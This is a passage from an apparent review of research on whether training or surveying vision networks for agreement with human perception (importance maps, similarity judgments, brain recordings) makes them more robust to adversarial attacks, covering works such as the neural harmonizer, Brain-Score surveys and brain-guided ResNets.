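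| Neural harmonizer, ImageNet accuracy | Same recipe without maps, for ResNet-50 and VGG16 | None |
| Neural harmonizer, perturbation tolerance | Networks without the full loss, for four architectures but not ResNet-50 | No figures in the paper's text |
| Human part maps, accuracy under AutoAttack | Adversarial training without part maps | None, but the gain was only one point |
| AligNet, agreement with people | Same teacher, no human answers | From none to most, depending on network and test |
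| AligNet, learning from one example | Same teacher, no human answers | Most |
| AligNet, ImageNet-A and BREEDS | None reported | Unknown |
| NIGHTS tuning, counting and finding clothes | Triplets from ImageNet labels | Little |
| Human soft labels, loss under a one-step attack | Uniform soft labels | Most |
| Failures found with AdaVision, accuracy on similar images | Equal number of plain images | About half |

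The controls for the harmonizer and the part maps remove the loss term that uses human data. They can show that adding the maps helped, but not whether the improvement came from the maps' content or from having an extra loss.

These controls matter most for the harmonizer's results on adversarial attacks, because a loss on the input gradient can make a network robust without any human data. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed this by penalising the gradient's size. The harmonizer compares blurred maps, so it might encourage smoother gradients even if every image had the wrong map.

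A direct test would be to train three ResNet-50s with the same recipe: one without maps, one with maps from other images of the same category, and one with the correct maps. If the networks trained with the wrong and correct maps were equally accurate under AutoAttack, the robustness would not come from the places people marked in each image.

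## Comparisons across many models

Researchers can also study the link between human agreement and robustness without training any networks. They measure how closely each of many existing networks agrees with people and how robust it is, then check whether the two are correlated. Such a survey can cover hundreds of networks, but it can't establish that agreement causes robustness, because a third factor may raise both.

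Suppose ten ordinary networks agree with people on 40% of a test and have 0% accuracy under attack, while ten adversarially trained networks agree on 50% and have 40% accuracy under attack. Agreement and robustness would correlate strongly across all 20 networks even if they were unrelated within each group, so training a network to agree with people might not make it more robust. The example is realistic, because in the PartImageNet++ experiments adversarial training alone raised both robustness and shared errors with people.

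A weak correlation is also inconclusive, because very few of the surveyed networks were trained on human data, so they rarely reach the levels of agreement that such training can produce. The harmonized networks, for instance, are exceptions to several of the trends below.

### Brain-Score and AutoAttack

Hoak and colleagues ran the largest survey that uses a strong attack, AutoAttack. They started with the 434 models in Brain-Score, a public library of tests that compare networks with biological vision. They removed models that were unavailable or unsuitable, including the seven VOne networks on which AutoAttack could not run, which left 118. They used 106 benchmarks of three types. Neural benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings from the primate visual cortex, behavioural benchmarks compare its responses with people's, and engineering benchmarks measure its performance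 on distorted or unusual images.

Hoak and colleagues used attack budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, at most a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget, so that the networks' accuracies would spread out instead of all falling to zero. They then averaged each network's scores within each type of benchmark and measured how much of the variation in accuracy under attack these averages explained.

| Benchmarks | Variance explained, at most | Budgets with a significant relation |
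|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | All three |
| Behavioural | 7.1% | 0.25/255 only |
| Engineering | 27% | 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 |

Even the neural average leaves 87% of the variation unexplained. The behavioural result is the weakest of the three, but it matters more for human supervision because importance maps and similarity judgments are behavioural data. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with accuracy at the two larger budgets, so networks that behaved more like people on those tests tended to be easier to fool.

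Tests of shape and texture predicted robustness best. Some use pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and record which of the two a network names. Networks that classified by shape more often tended to be more robust. The paper's conclusion describes these benchmarks as measuring a preference for texture, but a higher score means more reliance on shape. Two neural benchmarks that use texture images also predicted robustness well.

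The 106 benchmarks and three budgets give 318 correlations, and about 16 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold even if nothing were related. The best predictors concern the same property, which is reassuring, but some of them use similar images, so they aren't independent confirmations. The survey also doesn't separate shape preference from the training that produced it.

Comparing only adversarially trained networks removes adversarial training as a common cause. Reznik and colleagues did this with their generated pictures and computed six correlations between robustness and agreement with people's category choices. The values ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant. These tests could have missed a moderate relation, because all the networks came from the top of the robustness range and, with about 20 networks, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.45 to be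 significant.

More robust networks may agree better with people on images much further from natural photographs. Salvatore and colleagues generated images from noise. These looked to people like the assigned category only when they came from the most robust networks, and only in the few categories whose images varied in the fewest directions.

### Trends with accuracy

Two surveys from the Brown laboratory examined how networks' agreement with people changed as the networks became much more accurate on ImageNet.

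Fel and colleagues compared the saliency maps of 84 networks with ClickMe maps. Agreement peaked at 38% of the human ceiling for DenseNet-121 and declined among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, reached 22% of the ceiling, the same as BagNet-33, which classifies 63% of images correctly. Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off with Clicktionary maps and in the rapid animal-detection test.

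The decline from 38% to 22% corresponds to a fall in raw correlation from about 0.25 to 0.15, so even the best network agreed rather poorly with people. Half of the 84 networks did no better than the average ClickMe map, so part of the trend could come from how strongly each network's gradient favours the centre of the picture. Other maps of the same networks, such as attention weights, might show a different trend. The animal-detection result is harder to dismiss because that test measures decisions.

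Linsley and colleagues ran adversarial attacks on 283 networks, including 127 convolutional networks and 123 vision transformers. More accurate networks tolerated larger perturbations (a rank correlation of 0.70), but those perturbations matched human importance maps less well (−0.53). The most accurate network, a very large transformer called EVA, classified 89.57% of images correctly and tolerated perturbations about as large as adversarially trained ResNet-50s did. Its adversarial alignment was −0.15, meaning the attack fell slightly more on places people had not marked. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38.

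Architecture accounts for some of this pattern. Transformers were more tolerant than convolutional networks, but their perturbations were less well aligned. Many of the most accurate networks are transformers, so a trend with accuracy can partly reflect the difference between the two architectures.

The correlation of 0.70 may also exaggerate the gain in robustness, because any misclassified images counted as having almost no tolerance lower the averages of less accurate networks. Image size has a similar effect. EVA takes images 336 pixels wide, while many networks take 224, and the same change to every pixel has an ℓ_2 size 1.5 times as large in the larger image. The pattern was similar with an ℓ_∞ measure, which avoids the problem with image size.

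In the AutoAttack survey, engineering scores predicted accuracy at the two smallest perturbation budgets but did not significantly predict it at 1/255. This suggests that better general performance improves robustness only to a limited extent. Newer networks may take somewhat larger perturbations to fool, on average, and still fail almost completely at the budgets that adversarial training is meant to withstand.

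### The U-shaped relation

A different survey found that networks in the middle of the range of agreement did worst. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, started from a theory of how one agent can teach another about a new object. The teacher answers questions of the form "is the new object closer to j than to k?", and each answer carries one bit of information. If the student's own sense of similarity disagrees with the teacher's on a fraction ε of such questions, each answer conveys only

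C(ε) = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

useful bits, so the number of answers needed grows in proportion to 1/C(ε). With 10% disagreement, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with none, and with 30% about 8.4 times as many. At 50%, the answers are useless. At 90%, the factor is 1.9 again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can simply flip them. Learning should therefore be easiest when agreement is very high or very low.

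To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They measured few-shot learning on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small pictures, and collected the networks' accuracies on three natural-shift tests. The table shows average accuracy for groups of five networks. They measured agreement as the ordinary correlation between the networks' similarities and people's.

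| Networks | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Closest to average agreement | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest agreement | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

The paper describes the networks in the first row as less susceptible to adversarial attacks, but the claim is about ImageNet-A, not optimised perturbations.

The relation across all 491 networks is much weaker than the large differences between these small groups suggest. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how far each network's agreement lay from the average, in either direction, and controlled for ImageNet accuracy. This distance explained about 6% of the variance on ImageNet-A, 3% on ImageNet-R and 4% on ImageNet-Sketch, but about 20% on learning from a single example. For ImageNet-A, agreement itself was a better predictor than distance from the average, so a U-shaped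 curve doesn't describe that case especially well.

The theory is also a doubtful explanation for the U-shaped pattern in the data. It puts the lowest point at 50% agreement, which is chance, and assumes that the students on the left side know they disagree with people on most questions. There is no reason to expect an ordinary network to systematically reverse human similarity judgments, and a classifier trained on a few labels doesn't learn by flipping answers. The left side may instead reflect particular families of networks. For example, all the BEiT models had very low agreement and learned well from few examples. BEiT is a transformer that first learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures, and this training could explain both.

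Common causes probably also explain why high agreement with humans goes with high few-shot accuracy. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that training first on a larger version of ImageNet tended to raise both, as did learning from a stronger teacher network. The AligNet experiments fit this reading, because most of the improvement in learning from one example appeared even when the teacher had not learned from human answers.

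### Low-level, fine and coarse agreement

Some surveys seem to conflict because they measure different kinds of agreement. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested agreement about image quality. They used TID2013, a dataset of human quality ratings for 25 pictures, each distorted in 24 ways at five strengths. For each vision transformer they took from a public collection, they correlated these ratings with the distance between the network's outputs for the original and distorted pictures.

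Networks agreed with people less when they were larger, had seen each training image more times, or were trained with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) or stronger regularisation. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million had little effect when the total number of images seen stayed the same. Most of the changes that lowered agreement improve classification, and more accurate transformers agreed with people less. A classifier gains from ignoring blur or noise that doesn't change the category, but a person rating image quality has to notice it.

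The same tension appears within the training of a single model. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed CLIP as it learned. Its agreement with people about image quality peaked early and then fell, while it came to rely more on shape, as people do, and lost less accuracy when noise was added. The noise was not an optimised attack, so this gain is not evidence that CLIP became more robust to attacks.

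Judgments of whole pictures can be fine or coarse. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared two supervised vision transformers with four foundation models (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP), which are general-purpose networks trained on very large datasets. They tested whether people could predict where an internal feature would respond in a new picture, and whether people could describe what it represented. The more closely a network matched people's coarse comparisons in THINGS, the easier its features were to understand, with correlations of about 0.85. Ease of understanding was not significantly related to agreement on fine comparisons or on which regions of an image matter.

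That result is suggestive at best, since it rests on six networks and more than two dozen correlations, and the coarse comparisons of Levels gave weaker, non-significant results. A related study by Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, found that fine-grained agreement was uniformly high across models, so it can't explain much about how they differ. The attacks on untuned CLIP showed that high fine-grained agreement doesn't ensure robustness to attacks either.

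Neither study by Colin and colleagues included an attack, and their networks differed in more than one respect because each foundation model has its own training data and objective. Chang Ortega and colleagues avoided this problem by training 11 networks with the same architecture and data, varying only the objective. One network learned to predict an image's label, p(y | x), another learned how probable the image itself was, p(x), and the rest learned a mixture of the two.

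A mixture of training objectives did best on all six comparisons with people, which included BAPPS and ClickMe. This alone could easily be luck, because six winners picked at random from the 11 networks would all avoid the two trained on a single objective 30% of the time. The best mixtures were often near equal weights, which is stronger evidence. The experiment shows that the training objective can change several kinds of agreement with people without any human data, so a survey of models trained with different objectives may attribute the objective's effects to agreement. None of the six comparisons used an optimised attack.

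### Networks guided by brain recordings

Changing agreement directly and then attacking the network gives better evidence about cause. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, did so with brain recordings. The ventral visual stream is a sequence of brain areas that begins with V1, which responds to simple local patterns, and leads to areas that respond to whole objects. The researchers used functional MRI scans of one person who had viewed thousands of photographs, and repeated this procedure for each of seven areas:

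1. They trained a small network to predict the area's response to a photograph, using 8,859 photographs that the person had seen.
2. They used this predictor to estimate the area's response to ImageNet pictures that the person had never seen.
3. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify pictures in 50 ImageNet categories, with a second output layer that had to reproduce the estimated responses.
4. They removed the second layer and attacked the classifier.

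For an image x with estimated brain response r(x), and with h(x) for the second layer's output, the training loss was

L = cross-entropy + α ‖h(x) − r(x)‖²

All seven guided networks withstood ℓ_∞ PGD better than the controls, and guidance from later areas generally helped more. V1 and V2 gave the smallest improvement, V4 a larger one, and area TO the largest. The order was the same under AutoAttack and three other attacks, so the improvement is probably not due to masking that affects only PGD. Scans of three other people gave a similar order. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100.

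One of the four control networks had no second layer to train, and another had to reproduce the output of a predictor with random parameters. The other two received the estimated V1 or TO response to a different picture, which is similar to training on shuffled importance maps. None of the four was as robust as the guided networks, so an extra loss does not explain the gain in robustness.

Guidance also made the loss change more gradually around each image. To test whether this smoothness alone explained the guided networks' robustness, Shao and colleagues trained five other networks to have a comparably smooth loss by penalizing large parameters more strongly. The guided networks were still better at resisting perturbations computed on an ordinary network. They also chose shape over texture more often, a preference that predicted robustness in the Brain-Score survey.

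It is less certain that the benefit comes from brain data specifically, because the targets came from a trained network that had learned to predict brain activity, and learning from another trained network may itself help. A predictor of the same size trained on other data would be a useful further control. The researchers acknowledge that the advantage of later areas is also uncertain, because the TO recordings were less noisy and the TO predictor was the most accurate.

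The practical size of the gain is hard to judge. Shao and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on unmodified images, so falling from 80% to 20% counts the same as falling from 60% to 15%. Their comparison also included no adversarially trained network.

### A correlation that failed as a cause

A follow-up tested one explanation for these gains and showed that even a very strong correlation can be misleading. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the overall layout to narrow ones that carry fine detail. Earlier work had found that people recognise objects mainly from a middle band, the "human channel", with 28 to 56 waves across the picture. Brain guidance might make networks more robust by making them rely on this band.

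Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, first examined successful attacks on the guided networks and their controls. They measured a network's reliance on a spatial-frequency band by the share of the perturbation that fell within it. Across ten networks, reliance on the human channel had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness. The correlation was 0.87 for the broadest patterns, below 3.5 waves per picture, and −0.81 for the finest detail.

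They then trained new networks to rely on a chosen band by scrambling the positions of the waves outside it in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. This destroys the structure those waves carry but keeps their strength. The networks came to rely more on the chosen band, but those trained to use the human channel became less robust than ordinary ones, and the stronger version of the training reduced their robustness further. Combining the human channel with the broadest patterns also reduced robustness.

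Training on broad patterns alone improved robustness slightly. In a comparison with matched training, it shifted the networks' reliance toward those patterns two to four times as far as brain guidance had. But one version was no more robust than any of the brain-guided networks, and the other only matched the network guided by LO, a brain area in the middle of the robustness ranking. These robustness results come only from PGD attacks.

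The researchers conclude that the shift in frequency is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. A network can learn from scrambling which frequencies carry information, but not which patterns to extract. Importance maps don't specify those patterns either. In the new networks, the similarities between pictures barely moved towards those in the brain recordings, whereas direct guidance had changed them considerably. Shao and colleagues suggest that robustness comes from how a network arranges pictures by similarity. They cite earlier evidence that imposing only the coarse structure of this arrangement can reproduce the pattern of robustness gains.
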